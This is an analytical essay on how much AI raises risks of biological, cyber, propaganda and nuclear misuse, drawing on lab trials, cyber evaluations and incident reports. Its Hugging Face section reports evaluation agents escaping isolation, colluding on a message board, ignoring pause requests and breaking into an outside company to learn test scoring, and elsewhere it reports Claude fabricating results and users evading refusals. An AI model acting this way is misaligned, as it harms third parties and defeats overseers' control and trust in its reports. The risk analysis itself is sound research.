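Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest path to biological misuse needs only basic skills. As evidence that people can acquire these skills, they cite the roughly 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science that American universities awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students, some still at school, who enter an international biological engineering competition each year. But most of those students had teachers, so the figures show that many people can learn laboratory work, not that someone can learn it alone and in secret.

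The Active Site trial is better evidence on that point. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells within eight weeks, with no instructor. Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be hard because it depends on technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which people have traditionally learned from a mentor. YouTube was popular in both groups, which suggests that video can replace some of that mentoring. But YouTube is part of the baseline, so it makes novices more capable with or without AI and doesn't add to AI's uplift.

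Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also argue that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes succeed without expert training. But it doesn't show how many others tried and failed, and chemical synthesis, unlike much biological work, doesn't require keeping anything alive.

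The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, suggests that AI can help users "substitute for previously tacit knowledge acquired with decades of experience". Götting told Transformer that this may be possible because experts call some knowledge tacit only because nobody can hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of practice connecting them, whereas a model can. This could explain the high scores on troubleshooting questions. It doesn't apply to manual skill, or to knowledge that exists only within a team.

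### Where the two sides really differ

Both sides agree that some skills take years to learn and that AI can't do the manual work for a user. They disagree mainly about what the harmful outcome requires. Soviet factories had to produce weapons in quantity, store them and make them work in military conditions. The Soviet delays would be weaker evidence about a small group's chances if the group could cause an epidemic without doing most of that, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's examples remain relevant if even the simplest path involves several unfamiliar stages.

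They also differ over how much local adjustment a procedure needs. She thinks every move to a new laboratory requires some. Jia and colleagues put this skill at months to years in their table, so if she is right, the barrier is considerable even by their estimates. The difference between weeks and a year matters because, by Righetti's estimates, most would-be attackers give up within months. AI that shortened the time needed for local adjustment could therefore increase the number who succeed, even if it never replaced expert judgement.

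The University of Cambridge takes a middle position in its guidance on AI and biological threats, arguing that AI's usefulness depends on the stage of the work and on the actor, including how well they can absorb new knowledge. The dispute may therefore be partly about different actors, since a well-funded group might lack only basic skills.

### What trials can settle

Repeating the Active Site trial with 2026 models would test the two explanations for the first result. If wrong advice was the main problem, many more people should reach the practical work with a workable plan, and overall success should rise. If hands-on skill was the main problem, more people should reach the practical work but fail there. Researchers would need to record what participants used, as Rodriguez and colleagues did, because success rates alone can't distinguish between these outcomes.

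Such a trial is expensive, but AI developers can afford it. METR (2026) puts the cost of the first one at $1.9 million, comparable to that of a leading biology benchmark, though it also took a team of four more than a year. METR thinks researchers can now work faster, but that finding wrong advice in hundreds of pages of transcripts is still difficult. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models.

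A large increase in novices' success wouldn't raise risk by the same proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a repeat trial found fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. They evidently expected other obstacles to offset much of the gain.

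A trial of this design cannot settle the part of the dispute about organisations. Active Site supplied the building, equipment and materials, and participants practised the stages as separate tasks. They never had to set up a laboratory, adapt a procedure to it, keep a team together or avoid detection. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley suggests observing how working scientists use AI, where they get stuck and how they solve those problems. That would provide evidence about teams and long projects without asking anyone to imitate an attacker.

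The most important missing trial may be a hands-on one with people who already have some laboratory training. Hong and colleagues found no sign that biology experience changed how much AI helped participants, but nearly all of their participants were close to beginners. Most of the biosecurity specialists who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. Tacit knowledge is a smaller obstacle for trained biologists, and they can spot wrong advice more easily, but the published trials with such people have so far tested only their written work.

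## Code, autonomous execution and scale

Most of the work in a cyberattack consists of commands, code and messages, all of which a model can produce. An agent can run a command, read the result and choose the next one, so it does part of the job instead of telling the user how to do it. In contrast, a novice with excellent laboratory advice still has to do the laboratory work.

Users can lose much of the value of an AI's advice, as novices seem to have done when they took the virology troubleshooting test. An agent avoids many of these losses, so its uplift depends less on the user's skill.

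CSIS gives two reasons why AI has advanced furthest in cyber security: whole operations take place online, and AI training favours skills that are easy to check, such as coding. Quick checking also helps during an attack. A failed command usually returns an error within seconds, while it can take days to see that a cell culture has failed. An agent can therefore retry many times in a short time, unless a defender notices.

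### RAND's trial with chatbots

AISI commissioned the RAND cyber trial to find out how much AI helps attackers who are not experts. Aguirre and colleagues divided 157 people equally between a group that could use leading 2025 chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and a control group without AI. Participants were either novices or technically skilled. They attempted three simulated attacks covering network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws.

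Hardly anyone completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, so the results on those attacks show little about uplift except that the chatbots didn't make them easy. The 18-point gain among novices came on the easiest attack. With about 78 people in each group, a trial can reliably detect only differences of roughly 20 points or more at moderate success rates. Only some of these participants were novices, so this trial could easily have missed a real gain of that size among them.

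Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences were not statistically significant, and they exclude everyone who failed. If AI helped some slower people finish, the comparison would understate how much time it saved.

Refusals also slowed people down. Of the participants who had requests refused, 40% needed three or more follow-up messages.

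### The same challenges with agents

RAND's follow-up study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), had a very different result. The researchers gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running two publicly available models. It solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total, while the human participants had been given up to eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts that needed no real knowledge of cyber security, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

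Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install the agent could now complete these challenges. That is plausible, but they ran the agent themselves and did not test whether novices could. A novice might give up during installation or fail to notice that a process had stopped, although a chatbot could help with both.

The comparison also can't show how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from letting a model do the work, because the participants had chatbots based on 2025 models and the follow-up used agents based on newer ones. Testing the 2025 models as agents, and giving novices the 2026 models as chatbots, would separate the two effects. An assessor who only wants to know what an attacker can do today doesn't need to separate them.

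In one run, an agent used progress that a different model had already made on the same system. An organisation that only partly cleans up after an intrusion may therefore leave the next attacker a shorter distance to cover.

Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes NeuroGrid, a 72-hour hacking competition with 36 challenges. About 73% of the 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 teams without AI. The AI teams' advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams and narrowed towards the top. The organisers did not randomly assign teams to use AI, so the AI teams may have differed from the others in skill or commitment.

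### AISI's simulated company network

RAND's challenges each took an agent less than an hour, but a real intrusion can involve dozens of connected steps over days or weeks. To test agents on longer attacks, AISI built "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a corporate network that Anterola and colleagues use for their proposed threshold. Its 32 steps run from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish them.

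In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete runs. Mythos Preview, a restricted-access Anthropic model, finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The seven unsuccessful attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the simulation in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three, one more than Anterola and colleagues cite. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. The earlier version had never completed that one because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial equipment.

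Six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%, but an attacker who can retry freely doesn't need a high rate.

These results made an expert judgement from earlier in the year outdated. According to TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI systems could not reliably carry out long attacks without people. Agents lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. Three or six successes in ten attempts may still not count as reliable, but they show that a model can sometimes complete the whole sequence.

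An unfinished run could still be very useful to a skilled attacker, who could let an agent complete the first 18 steps and take over when it gets stuck. A novice might not know how to continue, so the same run could be useless to them.

AISI also estimates the length of task that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs. In February 2026 it estimated that this length, at an 80% success rate, was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Their task length is hard to measure because they solved nearly all of the longest tasks, and only six tasks took an expert eight hours or more.

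### What a defended target would add

In AISI's simulations, the agent starts with access to the network and faces no active defenders or defensive tools. Actions that would set off an alarm carry no penalty. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but does not claim that it could attack well-defended ones.

Detectable activity makes an attack less likely to succeed on a defended network. Suppose an agent completes an undefended 32-step attack 60% of the time. On a defended network, defenders might also notice and stop the attack at each step. If those chances are independent, they compound over the 32 steps, and the overall success rate falls quickly.

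| Chance of being stopped at each step | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 2% | 31% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 2% |

Even a modest chance of detection can therefore protect a target against a long attack. Retries would also help less, because defenders who have stopped one attempt may close the route it used. But the calculation assumes that defenders respond in time. An agent that needs only an hour may finish before anyone reads the alert. It could also choose actions that are harder to detect, though it would then work more slowly.

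Both research groups now want tests with active defenders. Sperisen and colleagues warn that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results will depend on how good the defenders are. An assessor would then need to describe the defenders as carefully as the attackers. Until such results exist, a model's score on an undefended network is best treated as an upper limit on what the same model, with the same tools and budget, would score on a similar network with defences.

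### What the operators brought to GTG-1002

Real attacks provide evidence about defended targets, but usually without a control group. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) says the group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

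Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. This division of labour shows which resources AI replaced.

| Resource | What AI supplied | What the operators brought |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Technical analysis, code, and sorting of stolen data | The skill to build the system and check its results |
| People | Most of the hands-on labour | Supervisors, and probably teams to continue the spying |
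| Tools | Operation of many tools at once | Mostly open-source software, linked by a custom framework |
| Time | Hours of continuous work on several targets | Minutes of review at important decisions |
| Purpose | Suggestions about which data was valuable | The choice of targets and of what to steal |

AI mostly replaced labour. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. If every four-hour run needed ten minutes of attention, one person could in principle supervise 24 runs at once. In practice the number would be lower, because someone had to check Claude's claims, which took time and expertise. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated data. For example, it claimed to have obtained login details that did not work.

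The share of work that AI did also doesn't measure how much the AI contributed to success. A few minutes spent choosing the right target or rejecting a false result might matter more than hours of routine searching. A state-sponsored group could probably have carried out at least some of these intrusions with human staff alone. Assessors can't calculate the uplift without an estimate of what the group would have achieved that way.

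According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, cybersecurity critics were sceptical of the account. Caution is reasonable because the 80 to 90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, based on the pace, volume and pattern of requests to its model, and because Anthropic sells the technology its report recommends to defenders. However, the report also includes details that make the agent look less capable, such as the fabricated results and the small number of confirmed intrusions.

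Anthropic predicted that groups with less experience and money could run campaigns like GTG-1002's. That campaign was weak evidence for the prediction because the group was well resourced. Later cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, are better evidence. The attackers include a politically motivated hacker, criminals and a state espionage operator. Each attacked several victims in a campaign that Anthropic judged would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. People still chose the targets and reviewed what to take.

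These are the most notable cases that Anthropic found, so they can't show how common such campaigns are. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined a broader set of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. They scored each account on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the observed or possible harm. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year studied to 56% in the second.

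Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of that increase. They also chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so their sample may over-represent the more active attackers. Their scores measure how much concern a case deserves, not how likely an attack is to succeed.

Attackers' technical sophistication correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of their risk score. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, although it used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It differed from them in having a system that let the agent link those techniques together. If this pattern holds, assessors should consider an actor's ability to organise agents as well as its ability to hack. Publicly available frameworks already provide part of the ability to organise agents.

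Only 54 of the 832 accounts (6.5%) used AI to move between systems inside a victim's network. Many more used it for preparation, such as writing malicious software.

### An intrusion that no attacker ordered

GTG-1002's operators chose their victims, but nobody chose the victim in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software, and the models had weaker safeguards than its public products. The agents found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, although they were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

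OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of the behaviour to tasks the agents could not solve. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. According to OpenAI, the intrusion did not improve their scores.

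METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by outside investigators whom OpenAI brought in, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk, and the results helped the rest reach milestones that none could have reached alone.

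The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. The investigators had access to more than a thousand transcripts but relied heavily on AI to read them, and they warn that the AI was often unreliable. Their report did not try to verify OpenAI's account.

OpenAI supplied the agents' models, computing power, software tools and position inside its own network, and it had also reduced the safeguards. An outside attacker would have had to obtain all of this, so the incident doesn't show that a novice could do the same with a public model. OpenAI's own assessment after the event is that the safeguards on its products would have detected the activity as unsafe. If it is correct, the danger lay mainly in how OpenAI used the model internally.

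People also had chances to shorten the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July, OpenAI's security team rebuilt the affected service, which incidentally erased the message board. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had created a new one. OpenAI did not connect the activity to Hugging Face until 20 July. The defences in the table above would have little effect if staff responded to alerts this way.

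### What this does to an actor-based model

Most risk models start with a person or group that wants to cause harm. Nobody at OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face, so a risk model that counted only malicious people would have put this risk at zero.

One solution is to treat the AI system as the actor. Irregular does this in its chart of cyber threats, which lists an AI model below the human attackers, with self-improvement and self-replication as the dangers. The Hugging Face agents needed neither ability. They were trying to score well on a test, which suggests that assessors should also look for ordinary goals that agents might pursue by harmful means.

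Each term in the calculation of expected harm then needs a different source of evidence. The number of actors becomes the number of times a developer or customer runs an agent. Willingness becomes the chance that an agent goes beyond its task, which depends on its training and the task rather than on political or criminal motives. Starting resources become the access and tools people have given the agent.

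A small chance of harm per run becomes a large one over many runs. If each run independently has a one in 10,000 chance of starting an intrusion, 20,000 runs have about an 86% chance of producing at least one. But the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in this test did not act independently, because one agent's discovery could draw in hundreds of others. Shared communication makes each incident larger, so an assessor should estimate how far harmful behaviour would spread as well as how often it would begin.

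Misuse and unintended action also call for different safeguards. Checking customers and refusing malicious requests can't stop an agent that nobody has asked to cause harm. Isolation, limited access, monitoring and a way for agents to stop when a task is impossible address that problem more directly. Assessors should therefore estimate the two risks separately before adding them. Some cases will combine the two, such as an attacker whose agents go far beyond the target they were given.

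### Cheaper attempts and more targets

AI can increase harm without making any single attack more likely to succeed. Irregular lists both greater expertise and a "scale upgrade", which lets an actor do more of what it can already do, such as sending targeted scams to many more people.

Ordinary attacks are hard to scale because they depend on people, who need pay, training and sleep. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out that fully autonomous systems could work continuously on many targets at once. The GTG-1002 campaign was partly autonomous, since its AI agents worked on several targets in parallel while people made the main decisions.

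Cheaper attempts also make more victims worth attacking. Suppose a criminal can expect to earn $5,000 from an attempt on each of 10 large firms, $200 from each of 1,000 medium-sized firms and $10 from each of 100,000 small ones. If an attempt costs $1,000, only the 10 large firms are worth attacking. At $100, 1,010 firms are, and at $5, all 101,010 are. Until then, the cost of an attacker's time had protected the small firms, which were never well defended.

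An assessor has to decide whether such a change matters for the specific harmful outcome. A hundred thousand small thefts could do great damage in total without bringing anyone closer to shutting down a power grid. But they could also overwhelm incident responders, making a larger attack harder to stop.

The cost of running a model still limits the most difficult attacks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models and found that each tenfold increase in computing power produced roughly the same additional progress. A well-funded actor can therefore get further than a poor one with the same model, but each further gain of the same size costs about ten times as much as the last.

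*Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, argues that these costs may favour attackers, because a defender may be unable to afford the best AI for every system it owns, while an attacker can concentrate on one part. If a thorough check costs $500 per system, a company with 1,000 systems would pay $500,000 to check them all, while an attacker could check ten for $5,000.

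Defenders have the advantage of shared costs, because when a software maker finds and fixes a flaw, every customer who installs the update benefits. CSIS reports that systems in a US government competition found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. The gap between those numbers also shows a disadvantage for defenders, who have to repair a flaw and get people to install the repair, while an attacker may only need to find it.

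### Why persuasion also needs an audience

Propaganda is digital too, but its effect depends on an audience that the model does not provide. CSIS adds that political influence requires integration with the platforms people use.

The number of people a message persuades depends on both its reach and its persuasiveness. It equals the number of people reached, multiplied by the share who engage and the share of those who change their minds. If 5% of the people reached engage with a message and 2% of those change their minds, the message persuades 0.1% of the people it reaches.

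| Propagandist | People reached | Persuaded without AI | Persuaded if AI triples persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown individual | 10,000 | 10 | 30 |
| Established media organisation | 10 million | 10,000 | 30,000 |

AI triples the result for both the individual and the media organisation, which adds 20 people for the individual and 20,000 for the organisation. The uplift goes mostly to actors who already have an audience. Anthropic has disrupted activity by users that include state propaganda institutions, which may already have one.

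Even if a model could argue better than a trained human in conversation, an unknown propagandist would still have to persuade people to start talking to the model. Experiments recruit their participants, much as laboratory trials supply the equipment, so they measure the share of participants who change their minds but not a propagandist's ability to reach people. An assessor would also need to know whether the change lasts and whether it affects what people do.

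AI could help an actor distribute persuasive messages by running many accounts or holding many conversations at once. Platforms may remove such accounts, and people may ignore them. A company whose chatbot already has millions of users faces neither obstacle. An actor who controlled that chatbot would have the persuasive system and the audience, so access to an existing service may be the most important resource in this case.

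### Doing without accomplices

Many harmful plans need several people, each of whom needs a reason to join and can refuse, make mistakes or go to the police. CSIS suggests asking how many "hands" AI removes from the workflow. This usefully supplements measures of skill, because someone who already knows how to cause a harm may still be unable to find enough people to help.

Suppose each member of a group has a 95% chance of keeping the plan secret. If their choices are independent, the chance that nobody reveals it is about 60% for a group of ten and 90% for a pair. Replacing eight of the ten members with AI agents would therefore remove much of the risk of exposure, even if the agents did the work no better. In arrest records that Righetti cites, lone actors in the United States went about five times as long as groups between their first preparatory act and their arrest, which suggests that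 the effect could be large.

AI agents can most easily make up for a shortage of people when the work is done at a computer. In RAND's scale of cyber operations, moving from OC2 to OC3 means going from one person to ten experienced professionals. Agents could do some of that work for much less money, but they would not provide a trusted employee inside the target organisation or the patience and judgement to direct a long campaign.

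Agents also need management. On the message board in the Hugging Face incident, they interfered with one another's work and ignored requests to pause. OpenAI found that they often accepted goals from other agents without enough suspicion. In one case, an agent noted in its recorded reasoning that an action was unauthorised, and within six minutes another agent told it to proceed. A human accomplice who objected might have been harder to persuade. Such an agent is easier for the person in charge to control, but also easier for someone else to redirect.

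Using a commercial model brings back some of the risk of exposure, because the provider can monitor the account. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 through the group's use of Claude, banned the accounts and notified the victims. A small group that replaces members with such a service has fewer people who might inform on it, but the provider might report it. Running an open-weight model on its own computers would avoid this monitoring, though the group would need the hardware and might have to accept a less capable model.

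Large institutions such as militaries depend on the cooperation of people who can question an order or refuse to carry it out. The US Defense Department requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. CSIS recommends testing whether that judgment remains meaningful when AI selects the threats, proposes the options and shortens the time for a decision. A person who only approves what the system recommends may do little to stop a harmful order.

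## Materials, facilities and access: what AI does not supply

AI agents can do some of the work of programmers and clerks, but they can't provide enriched uranium, a high-containment laboratory or permission to enter one. As AI makes advice and digital labour cheaper, physical resources account for more of the difference between actors who can cause a harm and actors who can't.

Suppose a harm requires the right science as well as the right materials and facilities, and AI helps only with the science.

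| Actor | Chance of having the materials and facilities | Chance of getting the science right, without and with AI | Overall chance, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual with no laboratory | 1% | 20%, 80% | 0.2%, 0.8% |
| Organisation with a laboratory | 80% | 20%, 80% | 16%, 64% |
| State with its own scientists | 90% | 95%, 99% | 85.5%, 89.1% |

AI makes the individual and the organisation four times as likely to succeed, but the organisation gains 48 percentage points and the individual only 0.6. It would take 80 such individuals to match the organisation's gain. The state gains 3.6 points, because it already had most of the science. The organisation gains the most because it already has the materials, facilities and access that AI can't supply, but lacks the science that AI can provide.

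### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear bomb needs weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, which are hard to obtain even with a large budget. Iraq under Saddam Hussein spent around $10 billion on a nuclear weapons programme and failed, according to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*.

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that AI could still bring some states closer to a bomb. Designing a weapon and hiding the programme have traditionally required rare specialists, and language models may come to replace some of their expertise. This could happen without developers intending it, because the skills in mathematics, coding and science that customers pay for in general-purpose models also apply to weapons. States with nuclear latency are best placed to benefit, since they already have scientists and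 industry.

Allison and Herzog expect AI to speed up design work quickly, while physical limits continue to restrict how much fissile material a state can produce. Producing that material also tends to expose a secret programme, because enrichment and reprocessing need large plants or leave detectable emissions. Inspectors therefore concentrate on the material rather than on weapon assembly, which a state can do in a small laboratory.

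AI might eventually make the material easier to produce too. Allison and Herzog suggest that models could help design enrichment plants and reactors. Combined with 3D printing, the models might let a state make components that export controls stop it from buying. The state would still have to build the plant and run it long enough to produce the material without anyone noticing.

Montgomery expects states to struggle to absorb AI into nuclear programmes, as they did with earlier technologies. Allison and Herzog, who cite this objection, reply that commercial AI is so widespread that most states will already have people who can use it. That answers only part of the objection, because someone who uses AI well at work may know nothing about running an enrichment plant.

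They model the problem as a race between concealment and detection. Concealment starts with a score of 20 and improves along an S-shaped curve, at a speed that depends on AI progress. Detection starts at 50 and improves in occasional jumps. The gap between the scores determines the chance that monitors notice a secret programme. The starting rate is an average of one attempt every 20 years, equivalent to ten technically advanced states each having a 0.5% chance of trying in a given year.

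The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years. In the last two columns, states become up to four times as likely to try once concealment is far ahead of detection.

| AI progress | Usual detection | Major investment in detection | Usual detection, more attempts | Major investment, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Steady | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
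| Very fast | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

In Allison and Herzog's model, better detection nearly eliminates the risk if AI progress is limited, but reduces it much less if progress is very fast. In the fast case, they favour controls on the technology itself and efforts to reduce states' desire for a bomb. They describe the model as a way to structure analysis, not as a forecast, and they chose many of its values because they seemed plausible.

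The model is also more informative about secrecy than about material. It caps concealment at 120 to represent physical limits, but that is about twice the level that detection reaches without major investment. With very fast AI progress, concealment overtakes detection after about a year despite this cap. The model also treats every undetected attempt as a success, although a state could keep its programme secret and still fail to make enough material. The chance of a new nuclear-armed state would therefore be lower than these percentages.

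### What a laboratory added to AI-designed viruses

The bacteriophage study that CSIS uses as an example shows how much work can remain in a biological project after AI has done the design. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute published the study in *Science* on 6 August 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The research could lead to new treatments.

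The researchers made and tested some of the AI-designed genomes, and only about one in 19 worked. If each design had the same chance of working, someone who could test only one would have about a 5% chance of finding a working virus. Testing ten would raise this to about 42%, and testing 50 to about 94%. The value of the same AI output therefore depends heavily on how many designs its user can make and test. The researchers also chose which of the thousands of candidates to make, so a less expert user might have had a lower success rate.

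The study shows that AI can contribute to the design of a complete, working virus, a task that until recently was done entirely by specialists. It doesn't show that AI can design a virus that infects people.

Automation could also take over some of the laboratory work. In another project that Hindustan Times describes, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The system tested more than 36,000 combinations of ingredients over six rounds and cut the ingredient cost of making a standard protein from $698 to $422 per gram. People still had to keep the laboratory running. Someone using such a laboratory would need less hands-on skill but would still need its owner's permission. Automation could therefore make access to equipment a more important barrier than tacit knowledge.

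### Five research projects that used Claude

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists, none of them novices working at home, used Claude for biological research that could also support weapons development.

| Research | What the scientists appeared to have | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that could make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily | Civilian researchers and a military research institute | Edited research write-ups, after Anthropic's filter had blocked work on a grant application |
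| How bird flu adapts to mammals | A credible institution and probably virus samples | Helped with study planning, data analysis and editing |
| How poxviruses evade the immune system | A state-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
| Venom molecules, mainly for new medicines | Support from a state research programme | Helped catalogue the molecules and build a system for designing new ones |
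| Redesigned toxins, largely for medical purposes | Support from a national research programme | Helped with computer-based design and progress reports |

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and it presents the cases as evidence of worrying research, not of an imminent attack. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*) that the company doesn't know whether the research was meant for weapons, but that such work at a military institution is concerning. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who reviewed the report before publication, saw the report as real-world support for the fear that bad actors are covertly seeking advanced AI. The scientists or their intermediaries got around Anthropic's regional restrictions, but a scientist in a country that Anthropic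 doesn't serve might do that simply to get a better research assistant.

The cases provide little evidence of how large the uplift was. Anthropic judged Claude's help with the bird flu project to be limited and mainly clerical, partly because its filters had confined the researcher to weaker models. Drafting an entire grant application, including the hypothesis and experimental design, is more substantial help. Nobody knows how long the scientists would have taken without Claude, or whether the planned experiments would work. Anthropic also withheld the names of the institutions and countries to protect the people involved, so outsiders cannot check its interpretation.

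The cases also don't show which actors pose the greatest risk, because Anthropic selected notable examples. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Because that search covered state institutions, it can't show how many lone novices are trying to misuse the model.

In one of Anthropic's conventional weapons cases, AI more clearly filled a particular gap. A group in northern Yemen already had rocket hardware and some expertise, and it used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers to develop guidance software. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the group's requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded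 a working device.

### Lone novices or organised groups

Cases like these support the criticism in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) that AI safety work neglects states and terrorist groups.

They also object to treating pandemic viruses as a stand-in for every other weapon. Chemical weapons, explosives and biological agents that don't spread between people require different technical steps, so a model that adds little to one threat may add more to another. Some developers publish tests for pandemic risk but not for chemical weapons or improvised explosives. The Amazon trial that Gupta and colleagues describe is a partial exception because it went beyond biology. But its participants had only a little training, so the complaint about groups and states still applies.

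Hersman and Nelson open with a 2023 White House briefing, where Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, showed officials test tubes of ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled properly. He said the recipe came from a chatbot. The demonstration alarmed officials, but it is weak evidence about what a novice could do, because Casagrande was an expert.

There is a reasonable case for concentrating on novices, because they are far more numerous and a developer's safeguards are more likely to stop them. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, thinks model safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not by themselves slow a sophisticated state with a weapons programme. Groups that have money and premises but lack scientists fall between these extremes. They could gain a lot from AI, and safeguards might still hinder them, so the lack of tests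 designed around them is a serious gap.

Filling this gap would require information that no single organisation has. Hersman and Nelson point out that governments hold classified intelligence about groups and states, while developers know what their models can do and how people use them. They propose partnerships in which staff with security clearances would study both kinds of information together.

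Because Anthropic built its biological filter mainly to keep novices from recreating known weapons, the filter allowed most of the poxvirus, venom and toxin work. Tightening it enough to stop such projects would also block a lot of legitimate medical research.

### How DNA screening raises the threshold

Defenders can make a harm harder to achieve by restricting the resources that AI doesn't provide. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) notes that existing controls centre on safe laboratory practices and on monitoring certain materials and synthesis techniques.

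In October 2026, RAND described a four-layer strategy against a pandemic-scale attack. It would limit access to dangerous information, keep attackers from obtaining materials, detect misuse early, and respond quickly while identifying who was responsible. Guerra expects people to find ways around any single safeguard, so the strategy aims to put obstacles along the whole path to an attack.

DNA synthesis screening is the main proposal for restricting materials. Many laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialist companies. Companies that screen their orders compare each one with known pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they investigate the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when the chemical synthesis of poliovirus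 showed how people could misuse the technology. In the mid-2000s, companies began developing screening software for voluntary use.

Voluntary screening puts careful companies at a disadvantage. Gammack points out in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning customers away, while a company that skips it may win those customers. Gammack runs a DNA synthesis company, so he would benefit if the law made his competitors bear the same costs.

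On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy with stronger enforcement, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains. NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and its main requirements are:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers.
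- Suppliers must check orders with software that NIST has verified, confirm who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- New benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse jobs that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- Violators can lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years.

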